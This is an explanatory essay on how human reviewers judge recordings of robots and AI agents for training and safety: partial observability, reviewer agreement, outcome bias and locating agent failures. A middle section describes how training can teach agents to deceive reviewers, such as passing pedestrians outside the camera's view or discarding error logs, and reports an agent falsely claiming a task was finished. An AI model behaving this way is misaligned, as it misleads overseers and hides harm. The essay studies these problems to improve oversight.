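The regret model assumes that the reviewer can recognise a good decision. Suppose she wrongly believes every delivery robot has an emergency brake that never fails. She may not mind a clip that ends with a robot speeding towards a pedestrian, because she expects the robot to stop. Engineers who use the regret model and know there is no such brake would conclude she likes the danger.

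Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that allows for mistaken beliefs. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the partial return, and $V(s_T)$ is what the reviewer expects, rightly or wrongly, after the clip's last situation. The program learns $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute her choice to her trust in the brake without changing the reward for endangering people.

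Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers what the person wants even if her beliefs are wrong. They also simulated two reviewers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four seconds each, that would take a person almost 17 hours. The simulation left out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. The program could learn the reward faster from those pairs, because the reviewer's expectations cancel out.

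The three models also differ on near misses. Suppose that waiting for a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1 for lost time, touching her carries a penalty of 100, and a close pass has a 5% chance of contact, the rate for the whole fleet. Each clip runs until the encounter is over, so the reviewer expects nothing further.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | −1 | 0 | −1 |
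| Close pass, no contact | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Close pass, contact | −100 | 4 | −100 |

When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the average returns of the available actions. A close pass has an average return of −5, which is 4 lower than waiting, so its regret is 4 whether or not the robot touches anyone. Under either of the other two models, a reviewer would prefer the near miss to waiting. But if the clip stopped just before the robot drew level with the pedestrian, a reviewer who knew the risk would give the close pass a bootstrapped return of −5 and prefer waiting. The robot can therefore learn a different behaviour depending on where engineers cut the clip.

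Knox and colleagues' experiment can't show which column real reviewers would follow, because nothing in their game happened by chance.

### Making reviewers fit the model

Engineers can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar grid games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each clip's partial return or regret and taught others to work it out. For a third group, they changed only the question on the screen, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

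| Change | Target | People per group | Choices moved towards target? | Better policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the method | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach the method | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach in one game, ask in another | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach in one game, ask in another | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
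| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number isn't possible in practice, because calculating it requires the reward that the program is trying to learn. Teaching people is possible but tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game. In that experiment, regret described the choices of untrained people better than partial return described the choices of people trained to use it. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that people lean towards regret without being told to.

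A final experiment added chance, with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on choices. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct attention to where a path led, but it significantly moved choices towards regret. Each group had only 10 people, so either result could change if the experiment were repeated. A delivery company should still test its wording on clips with known answers, because an obvious phrasing may not have the intended effect.

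### Did the labels teach the policy anything?

Suppose the delivery company trains a policy on its reviewed log, and the robots running it rarely pass too close to anyone. The policy might have driven just as well with meaningless labels, so the managers can't be sure that the reviewers' work helped.

Shin and colleagues checked for this on 17 standard datasets by replacing every reward with zero or with the dataset's average. On a log from a moderately skilled hopping robot, the policy scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with the constant one. On the larger maze, the score fell from 135 to 31. They also tested a policy that acted at random. The best of these three alternatives scored at least a quarter below the policy trained on true rewards on only five datasets, which they used for their main tests of OPAL.

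Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* that learning from logs can produce good and safe policies on many benchmark datasets even when the rewards are the negatives of the true ones. They trace this partly to offline algorithms being pessimistic about anything the log doesn't contain, which teaches the policy to stay in familiar situations, and partly to logs tending to contain a limited and favourable selection of behaviour. If most of the delivery log shows careful driving, a policy that stays close to it will mostly drive carefully, whatever the reviewers wrote.

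The company can measure what the labels contributed by training a second policy with the same algorithm, log and settings, but giving every step the same reward. It could also train a third policy on the same pairs of clips, picking each winner by coin toss. Suppose robots make close passes in 2% of the logged episodes, 0.5% of episodes under the policy trained on reviewers' labels, and 0.6% under the constant-reward policy. The labels would then account for only 0.1 of the 1.5 percentage points of improvement.

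Even that difference of 0.1 percentage points would be hard to confirm, because reliably telling 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 86,000 test episodes per policy. The company would learn more from a log that mixes careful and reckless driving, where a policy trained without useful labels should do visibly worse.

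## What do reviewers miss in a recording?

A reviewer can miss a danger because the recording doesn't contain it, or because she sees it but doesn't recognise it. Paying closer attention helps only in the second case.

### What the camera leaves out

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgments of video clips. The hand appeared to grasp an object from the camera's angle, but it wasn't holding it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an early case of reviewers misinterpreting what they saw. Rewinding the clip wouldn't have helped, because every frame came from the same angle.

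If a delivery robot's only camera faces forward and covers 90 degrees, a pedestrian passing half a metre to one side leaves the picture while she is still half a metre ahead, so the video never shows the moment when she is closest. A silent video also leaves out a shout. No video records force, so brushing a coat can look much the same as knocking an ankle hard.

### How blind spots affect training

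If the company trains its robots on labels from such videos, the robots may learn to make their close passes out of the camera's view. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever reviewers prefer, and they will tend to prefer clips that show nothing bad.

Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when people compare episodes they can only partly see. They assume that the reviewer guesses what probably happened out of view and tends to choose the episode with the higher expected return, or total reward. Let $G$ be an episode's true return and $G_{obs}$ the return that the reviewer expects after seeing the recording. Her two possible errors are

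$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{obs})$$

where $E^+$ is how much she overestimates the episode and $E^-$ how much she underestimates it. Ordinary training on her choices leads to the policy with the highest average $G_{obs}$, which is the one that looks best. Compared with the policy that is truly best, it can go wrong in two ways:

- **Deceptive inflation:** reviewers overestimate the policy more on average, and it looks better to them.
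- **Overjustification:** reviewers underestimate the policy less on average, but its true return is lower.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for an on-time delivery and loses 20 for passing close to a pedestrian. It loses 4 points for the time spent waiting for her, and 3 for stopping to keep the camera on her. Once she leaves the frame, a reviewer can't tell a close pass from a wide one. A trusting reviewer who thinks 10% of such passes are close expects a return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 8, while a suspicious reviewer who thinks half are close expects 0.

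| What the robot does | True return | Trusting reviewer expects | Suspicious reviewer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, in view | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Passes closely, out of frame | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| Passes widely, out of frame | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Passes widely, stopping to keep her in frame | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On a narrow pavement, the robot can only wait or pass closely. The trusting reviewer's choices favour the close pass, which she overestimates by 18, so the result is deceptive inflation. She would favour waiting if she suspected that more than 20% of the unseen passes were close.

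On a wide pavement, the suspicious reviewer's choices favour the robot that keeps stopping. She no longer underestimates the robot, but its true return is 7 when it could have been 10, which is overjustification. On the same pavement, the trusting reviewer can't tell the two out-of-frame passes apart, so her choices can't teach the robot to keep its distance.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy isn't the best, and the best policy looks worse than it, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these effects. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and recordings without random noise. Their definition of deception covers any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some other goal, so the agent doesn't have to intend to deceive.

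The paper's examples involve a program that installs software while a person judges it from a log. In the first, the program can discard error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as one it never attempted. If the person isn't suspicious enough, training favours discarding the errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the program turns on detailed logging, which the person dislikes. Training still favours the detailed logging if the person is too suspicious. In simulations with an artificial reviewer, the program switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

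Engineers could correct for the reviewer's guesses if they knew them. When Lang and colleagues built the artificial reviewer's exact beliefs into the training, the training found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. Real reviewers differ in how suspicious they are, and engineers would have to measure that. Even if engineers knew the reviewers' beliefs exactly, they couldn't distinguish two behaviours that always leave the same recording.

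### What the user wanted and what came before

A log can contain every action and still lack the context that makes an action safe or unsafe. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on written episodes, changing one feature of the situation at a time. In one episode, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The original mentions a video editor that is still running, and a variation mentions an intensive-care monitor. Other variations change how many people an action affects, whether somebody can stop it before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it, none of which appears in a log entry that records only "message sent".

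People also had trouble when the request was unclear. To check the automated judges in their test, Shang and colleagues had three people label each of 251 samples. They dropped eight samples, four because the context was ambiguous and there was no clear user request, and four because more than one label was defensible. They later removed the ambiguous scenarios from the test as well.

Four in 251 is less than 2%, but these were short episodes that researchers had already selected and edited. A company's ordinary logs probably contain more requests that only make sense to the person who made them. In *UI-Mate*, a report on an agent that operates desktop software, Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026) notes that users seldom specify which tools, templates and naming conventions they want. The team also says that a recorded run alone isn't enough to determine whether the task succeeded, and uses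 a program that inspects the computer's final state. A reviewer with only the screenshots may see the agent save a spreadsheet but be unable to tell whether it saved the right numbers.

The missing information may also come from earlier in the same episode. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 619 failures of six computer-use agents to the steps that caused them. In one episode, a user asks for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The agent fails to open his order history at step 3 but carries on. The mistake becomes visible only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reports that it has finished.

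In 78.1% of the errors that Hu and colleagues annotated, three or more steps passed between the cause and the first visible sign of trouble. The median delay was 17 steps. A clip that started ten steps before the visible error would miss the cause more than half the time, and labeling that clip unsafe would make training penalise steps that only exposed the mistake. The delay may be shorter in everyday work, because Hu and colleagues designed tasks in which one job depends on the output of another, which lets errors spread further.

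### Filling the gaps

Another camera could cover a blind spot, but having reviewers watch the second view separately for all 650 flagged episodes in the delivery fleet would double the work from 33 hours to 65. The company could save most of the extra time by showing the second view only when a pedestrian leaves the first. It would still have to buy and maintain the cameras, and it would be filming more people without their consent.

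Telemetry, the measurements a robot logs alongside the video, can supply some of what cameras don't record. A distance sensor can show how close the robot came to a pedestrian, and a jump in motor current may indicate contact. The readings need to be displayed so that reviewers can follow them while watching the video. If the sensor missed the pedestrian, its readings would make a close pass look safer than it does on video.

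Extra logs can change the verdict on a software agent's work. Hu and colleagues point out that leading agents often work through typed commands and produce few screenshots, so a judge who relies on screenshots may see little of what they did. On one set of desktop tasks, GPT-5.5's official score was 45.1%, but it scored 85.0% when an automated judge also read the terminal output and tool-call logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher one counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A human reviewer would need time to read the extra text.

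Lead-in footage helps when the cause comes before the clip. Adding ten seconds before every ten-second clip doubles the viewing time if the reviewer sees each clip on its own. It adds nothing if she has just watched the whole episode, as in Chirra and colleagues' procedure. For the computer-use failures, a lead-in of 17 steps would include the cause in about half of them.

Reviewers could also have the option of answering "cannot tell". Without it, a reviewer who can't see the pedestrian has to guess, and engineers can't distinguish her guess from something she saw.

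The engineers then have to decide what to do with the uncertain clips. If they leave these clips out, the cost function has no labels for exactly the situations where the robot was hard to see. The company would also undercount close passes. If 40 of the 160 flagged close passes came back as "cannot tell", only 120 would remain. If the engineers treat uncertain clips as unsafe, the robots learn to keep people in view even when it wastes time. This is overjustification again, though the company might accept it on a crowded pavement. The engineers could also send the uncertain clips to someone with access to every sensor, but this costs the most per clip.

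Lang and colleagues suggest a cheaper method that combines a few judgments based on full information with many based on partial recordings. For the delivery fleet, the fully informed judgments would show how often a pedestrian who left the frame had been too close. Managers could tell reviewers this rate, which would correct those who are too trusting or too suspicious. They would have to measure it again for each new policy, because the rate can change as the robots learn.

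They also suggest letting reviewers ask the agent about things the reviewers couldn't see. This helps only if reviewers can find out what the agent actually knows, which is still an unsolved problem.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Reviewers also miss things that are in the recording. One sign of this is that two people can watch the same episode and reach different verdicts.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people judge 106 recordings of an agent carrying out tasks on websites. At least two annotators judged each recording, after practising on ten others with known answers. They decided whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and separately judged how well the agent had worked, without blaming it for obstacles such as a login page.

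The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 21 or 22 recordings (the paper gives both numbers), so they agreed on about 79%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of recordings on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of "success" verdicts but to random recordings. The kappa for outcomes was 0.57, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 52% of recordings by chance. Their actual agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

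Agreement on process was lower, with a kappa of 0.45 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.36 when the researchers converted detailed scores into yes or no by counting scores of 0.8 or higher as a success. A safety review of the delivery fleet is more like the process question, because it concerns how the robot drove, not just whether the parcel arrived.

Kappa is particularly useful when the event is rare. Suppose two reviewers watch the same 1,000 random delivery episodes and each reports 20 close passes, but only 10 are the same. Each reviewer has missed half of what the other found, yet they agree on 98% of the episodes. Chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, so kappa is only 0.49.

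Reviewers can agree more often when the question is narrower. In Shang and colleagues' study, three annotators judged whether an action avoided the risk in its scenario, and all three gave the same answer for 70 of 84 actions. Their agreement on that question, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.76, but it was only 0.51 when they judged how fully the agent's written reasoning had recognised the risk. A delivery company would therefore probably get more consistent answers by asking whether the robot came within arm's length of anyone than by asking whether it drove considerately.

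### Visible mistakes that people overlooked

After the website annotators gave their own verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the verdict and reasoning of an AI judge. The annotators then changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six. Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure.

One annotator described several of these cases. An agent was asked to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. It set the search filters correctly, so the annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another run, the agent found the right page of neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave the list to the user. In a third, it listed services offered at parcel collection points, but no screenshot showed those services. The annotator accepted them because they sounded normal, and admitted to sometimes filling gaps with "likely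 true" background knowledge. Lang and colleagues' trusting reviewer does the same, but this annotator could have checked the screenshots.

Some annotators may have deferred to the AI judge. Their agreement with it rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, while their agreement with each other barely changed. Disagreements between annotators about outcomes fell from 21 to 18, but kappa between them fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, presumably because more verdicts were now failures, which made agreement by chance more likely.

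Expert labels can contain similar mistakes. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench. The expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open an item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone screenshot. The expert was applying different guidelines, so some of the 8 may not be oversights.

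### Restarting failed runs to find the mistake

Two reviewers can agree on a label and both be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check labels without relying on another person's opinion. It studies coding agents that try to fix reported bugs in real software, where tests determine whether the fix works.

Their method is to return a failed run to an earlier step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. The agent's choices are partly random, so it may do something different each time. The value of a point in the run is

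$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\; B - t \text{ steps left})$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened up to step $t$ and $B$ is the limit on the number of steps, in this case 100. The damage done at step $t$ is the drop in value:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

In a failed run, the estimated chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at 0, so the drops add up to that success rate. If the agent fixes a bug half the time and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at one step, that step accounts for 80% of the loss.

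To rebuild each starting point, the researchers reran the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the system and checked that every result matched the original. They discarded any run with a mismatch, which often came from a command that had printed something random. They used only tasks that the agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, had solved in two to six of eight attempts, because there is little chance of success to lose on a task it almost never solves. This left 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts each.

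In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. When restarted after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search, but only because it had misjudged which part of the code contained the bug. When restarted after that step, it succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts. Three AI judges placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A human reviewer placed it at step 20.

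The reviewer, who had a background in software engineering, labelled 40 runs, 30 failed and 10 successful, without knowing how any had ended. For each run, the reviewer marked the earliest mistake or answered that there was none. The researchers compared these labels with the largest drop in the chance of success in each failed run and with the run's point of no return, the step from which they could be confident that this chance stayed below 15%.

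| Reviewer's label | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 2 |
| After the largest drop, up to the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |
| No mistake found | 7 |

In 18 of the 23 runs where the reviewer marked a mistake, the marked step came after the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers had enough restarts before and after 10 of the marked steps to measure the change directly, and at 5 of them the chance of success did not drop. The reviewer was better at recognising good work, and marked a mistake in only one of the 10 successful runs. The two newest AI judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each did so in eight.

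The results for the AI judges are based on more data. Four of them marked 95 different steps that the researchers could test, and 64 of these (67%) showed no drop. With a second, weaker agent from the same model family, the figure was 63%.

These labels would have been a poor guide for intervening. The researchers estimate that restarting runs at the point they chose from their measurements would have raised the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever an AI judge saw a mistake would have lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges would have interrupted runs that were going to succeed.

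The decisive steps were easy to overlook. The agent was only reading in 81% of them, and most came before it had changed any code. Only 6% were edits, but the AI judges put 31% of their labels on edits. Shen and colleagues conclude that the judges look for evidence of a mistake, which tends to appear when the agent acts on a wrong idea rather than when it adopts one. The human reviewer's late labels fit the same explanation, although one person's labels can't establish it.

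### How much can restarts show?

Five of the ten marked steps showed no drop, but with so few steps, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 24% to 76%. Many of the measurements are also coarse. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the researchers could reliably detect only drops of about 0.3 or more, so some of the steps that appeared harmless may have done modest damage.

In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, with no single step responsible for half of the loss. Asking a reviewer for the first mistake in such a run forces her to pick one step from a gradual decline. In simulated repetitions, even the full set of restarts found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Marking a stretch with a start and an end, as *FLORA*'s annotators do, seems to suit these failures better.

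The study covers coding tasks and agents built on two open-weight models from one family. It used one human reviewer, so it can't show how much reviewers differ. Robots would be harder to test this way, because a delivery company can't restart a robot's real encounter with a pedestrian from the same moment 32 times. It could try this in a simulator and measure the chance of contact from each second onwards, but the results would depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrian moved.

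The restarts can also give the wrong answer in safety work, because they compare each step with what the agent usually does from that point. Suppose a delivery robot passes too closely in 95% of its encounters on narrow pavements and waits in the other 5%. Just before it decides, its chance of keeping a safe distance is 5%, and once it has started to squeeze past, the chance is 0. The drop is only five percentage points, because the robot was almost certain to pass too closely anyway. A reviewer who marks that decision as the mistake is right, even though 16 restarts on each side would probably show no clear drop.

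## Does a good ending hide a bad decision?

Unlike most reviewers, the one who searched those coding runs for mistakes did not know how any of them had ended. Chirra and colleagues' procedure is an example of the more common practice, in which the reviewer watches the whole episode before labelling its segments. When she judges a delivery robot's close pass by a pedestrian, she has already seen whether the two touched, which is information the robot could not have had when it decided to go.

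Psychologists distinguish two effects of knowing how an episode ended. Hindsight bias makes the ending look more predictable than it was. A reviewer who sees a contact might put its chance at 40% when it was 5%. Outcome bias affects the rating of the decision itself. A reviewer may accept that the chance was 5% and still rate the pass as worse than an identical one that ended harmlessly. The company might reduce hindsight bias by showing the 5% next to the video, but that wouldn't remove outcome bias.

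### The same decision with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to isolate outcome bias by telling people the probabilities and changing only the outcome. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

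Across all matched cases, decisions with good endings scored 0.70 points higher. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions of every case and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

When asked, seven of the last eight student participants said the ending shouldn't count, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the endings, but all four had rated the successes higher.

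Participants could still have suspected that a doctor knew something they didn't, so another experiment used a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the guaranteed $200 instead, people still considered how the gamble would have turned out, rating his choice 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Someone reviewing a delivery robot's logs might similarly mark it down for waiting at a kerb if the pedestrian then turned away and left the path clear.

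Outcome bias can also lead people to prefer the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision making how willing they were to let a classmate choose cards for them. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Each red card won $20. Switching is a mistake after a red card but makes sense after a black one, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both draws, and so had wrongly switched after a red card, 13 became more willing to let her choose and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that she lost both, and so had rightly switched after a black card, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

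Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

| Who decided | Year | Rating after success | Rating after death | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Doctor | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
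| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Only 44 participants in the replication said that the outcome shouldn't count, a much smaller proportion than among the 1988 students. Even these 44 rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a death (0.96).

Neither study included a version without an ending, so it is unclear from the figures whether a success raises the rating, a death lowers it, or both. The difference matters for the delivery fleet, where 190 of the 200 close passes end well. If good endings raise ratings, they affect nearly every close pass in the log. If only bad endings change ratings, reviewers are too hard on the 10 contacts and about right on the rest.

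### Experts and near misses

Experience does not seem to stop people from judging a decision by its outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who didn't know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

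Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Injury severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. This is probably the closest of these experiments to a safety review, since professionals were judging recorded work in their own field. But every patient had suffered some harm, so the study only compares injuries of different severity.

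In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance prevented the harm. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but clearly differently after a failure.

In further studies, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who had none. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a reviewer who watches 190 harmless close passes may gradually stop worrying about them without lowering her estimate of the risk.

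Managers who read only the totals could make the same mistake. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable on a pass-or-fail record than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure. Similarly, a robot model that squeezed past 20 people without touching any of them would have a better record than one that nearly always waited but touched someone once.

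All of these participants were judging other people. Reviewers might be less inclined to blame a robot for bad luck, or they might rely on the ending more because they have little idea what the robot detected. A delivery company could find out by running its own version of Caplan and colleagues' test, showing some reviewers a full clip of a robot passing close to a pedestrian and others the same clip cut off just before the robot draws level with the pedestrian. If the ending shifts verdicts by 30 percentage points, about 40 independent ratings of each version would usually be enough to detect it. The cut version would also provide ratings made without any ending, which the bypass experiments lacked.

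### When the ending is evidence

Taking the ending into account isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but outside the laboratory, a reviewer can learn from the ending something that is missing from the recording.

Suppose that half of the delivery fleet's close passes leave a small gap, with a 1% chance of contact, and half leave almost none, with a 9% chance. The average is 5%, as before. The reviewer can't tell from the camera angle which kind she is watching. If the robot touches the pedestrian, the chance that it left almost no gap rises from 50% to

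$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.01} = 90\%$$

She is right to give that pass a worse rating. If nothing happens, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.91}{0.91 + 0.99} \approx 48\%$$

A contact is strong evidence that the robot drove dangerously, but a harmless ending is hardly evidence that it drove safely, so a reviewer who becomes much more lenient after one is making a mistake.

If the screen showed a distance reading for the gap, the ending would no longer help her judge that pass. Reviewers have less reason to look at how an episode ended when the recording is better.

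### How lucky episodes reach the training data

If the delivery company labels its 200 close passes by what happened, it calls 190 of them safe. RLSF penalizes a step only if most of its labels are "unsafe", so the robot would not be penalized for a close pass.

A milder bias could have the same result. Suppose reviewers mark 75% of close passes as unsafe when they end in contact, but only 44%, or 31 percentage points fewer, when they don't. The 31-point gap comes from the anaesthetists, so it is only a rough guide to how delivery reviewers would judge. These rates give 7 or 8 unsafe labels on the contacts and about 84 on the near misses. The total is 91 out of 200, which is less than half, so the learned cost is again zero. If the reviewers had judged the near misses as they judged the contacts, there would have been 150 unsafe labels and the learned cost of every close pass would have been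 above zero.

Triage can exclude lucky episodes before a reviewer judges them. Baron and Hershey observe that organisations seldom open an inquiry into a decision that turned out well. If people review only the episodes that a contact sensor flags, engineers who treat the rest of the log as normal driving add 190 near misses to the examples of what the robot should do.

Because the reviewers would see only the close passes that ended in contact, they might also conclude that close passes nearly always do. An engineer who compared the 10 contacts with ordinary driving might blame something the contacts shared, such as wet pavement, without knowing that it was equally common among the near misses.

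Copying only successful episodes, a natural precaution in behaviour cloning, has a similar problem. If the company drops the 10 episodes with a contact, close passes fall from 2% of the log to 1.9%. Robots trained on the rest will pass close to people almost as often as the old ones did.

The filter can even increase the share of close passes if success includes arriving on time. Suppose that on 200 other occasions robots met pedestrians on narrow pavements and waited, which made 40 of those deliveries late. The filter removes the 40 late runs and the 10 with contact. Of the 350 encounters that remain, 190 are close passes, so their share has risen from 50% to 54%. Each removal looked reasonable, but a policy trained on the remaining encounters learns to wait less often than the robots in the log did.

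### Counting endings instead of judging them

Endings have one advantage over opinions, which is that reviewers' beliefs don't affect them. If the log records every contact, the share of close passes that end in contact equals the true rate on average, and over thousands of passes it would be very close to the true 5%.

Smaller numbers leave a lot to luck. The chance that 20 close passes produce no contact at all is

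$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A pilot project with 20 close passes therefore has more than a one in three chance of appearing perfectly safe. With 200 passes, the estimate would usually fall between 2% and 8%, which is enough to show that close passes are dangerous but not which ones. If engineers divided the 200 passes evenly among ten kinds of place, such as bus stops and school gates, each kind would have only 20. Even if the risk were 5% everywhere, three or four of those places would probably show no contacts, and a model trained on the contacts could learn that robots may pass close to people there.

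Human judgment has the opposite weakness. An experienced reviewer can recognise the danger in a single clip, without waiting for 20 more, but a systematic error doesn't average out. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of contact at around 3% when it is really 5%, and its estimates vary by about half a percentage point. Its typical error is then about 2 points, however many clips it watches. The typical error of a simple count is

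$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of close passes. That is 4.9 points for 20 passes and 1.5 for 200. The count becomes more accurate than the panel at about 112 passes. The exact figure depends on the invented size of the panel's error, but the pattern is general: judgments are more useful when a risk is new or rare, and counts are more useful once there is plenty of data.

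If the count comes to 5% over several hundred passes and the panel keeps estimating 3%, the company knows roughly how far to correct the panel's estimates. It can then apply that correction to situations too rare to count.

Engineers can also lose the information in the count by rounding a model's predictions. A model that predicts the probability of contact can learn to give a close pass a cost of 0.05, and if the cost limit is low enough, these small costs can still discourage close passes. If the engineers round each prediction to "safe" or "unsafe", 0.05 becomes "safe" and close passes no longer add any cost.

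### Policies that copy good luck

Luck causes a more direct problem for return-conditioned policies, which became popular with Decision Transformer in 2021. Such a policy is a network trained on a log to predict the agent's action from the situation and the total reward that followed (the return). To use it, engineers enter a high return, and the network outputs the action that went with high returns in the log.

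This fails when good returns come from luck. In the earlier comparison of near misses, waiting for a pedestrian scored −1, while a close pass scored 0 or, if the robot touched her, −100, for an average of −5. Waiting is therefore better. But the policy learns the probability of an action $a$ in situation $s$ given the return $R$, which is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P(R \mid s, a)\; P(a \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

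Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the robots in the log took the action, and $P(R \mid s, a)$ is how often that return followed. If engineers ask for the best return in the log, which is 0, the probability of waiting is zero, because waiting never scores 0, so the policy squeezes past every time. It has correctly learned what the robots did in the episodes that scored 0, but those robots were lucky, and squeezing past won't always score 0.

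The difficulty goes away in a world without chance, because an action in a given situation always brings the same return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba made the general argument in 2022 in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They proposed grouping episodes by features that don't reveal how chance events turned out, then replacing each episode's return with its group's average. In the delivery example, every close pass would be assigned a return of −5 and every wait −1, so a policy asked for the best available return would wait. *Dichotomy of Control*, published later that year, pursued the same aim by conditioning the policy only on what the agent can influence. Gao and colleagues' method for preference comparisons also averages over likely futures.

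Averaging works only if the log contains some of the bad endings. If it has 20 close passes and none happened to end in contact, the group's average is 0 and the policy still tends to squeeze past. A reviewer could help here, because she can recognise a close pass as dangerous even though none has hurt anybody yet.

### Hiding the ending from reviewers

Radiologists who know what happened to a patient read a chest X-ray differently from those who don't, according to a case commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. The commentary recommends that people classifying diagnostic mistakes not be told the outcome, and that an independent panel assess the process of care.

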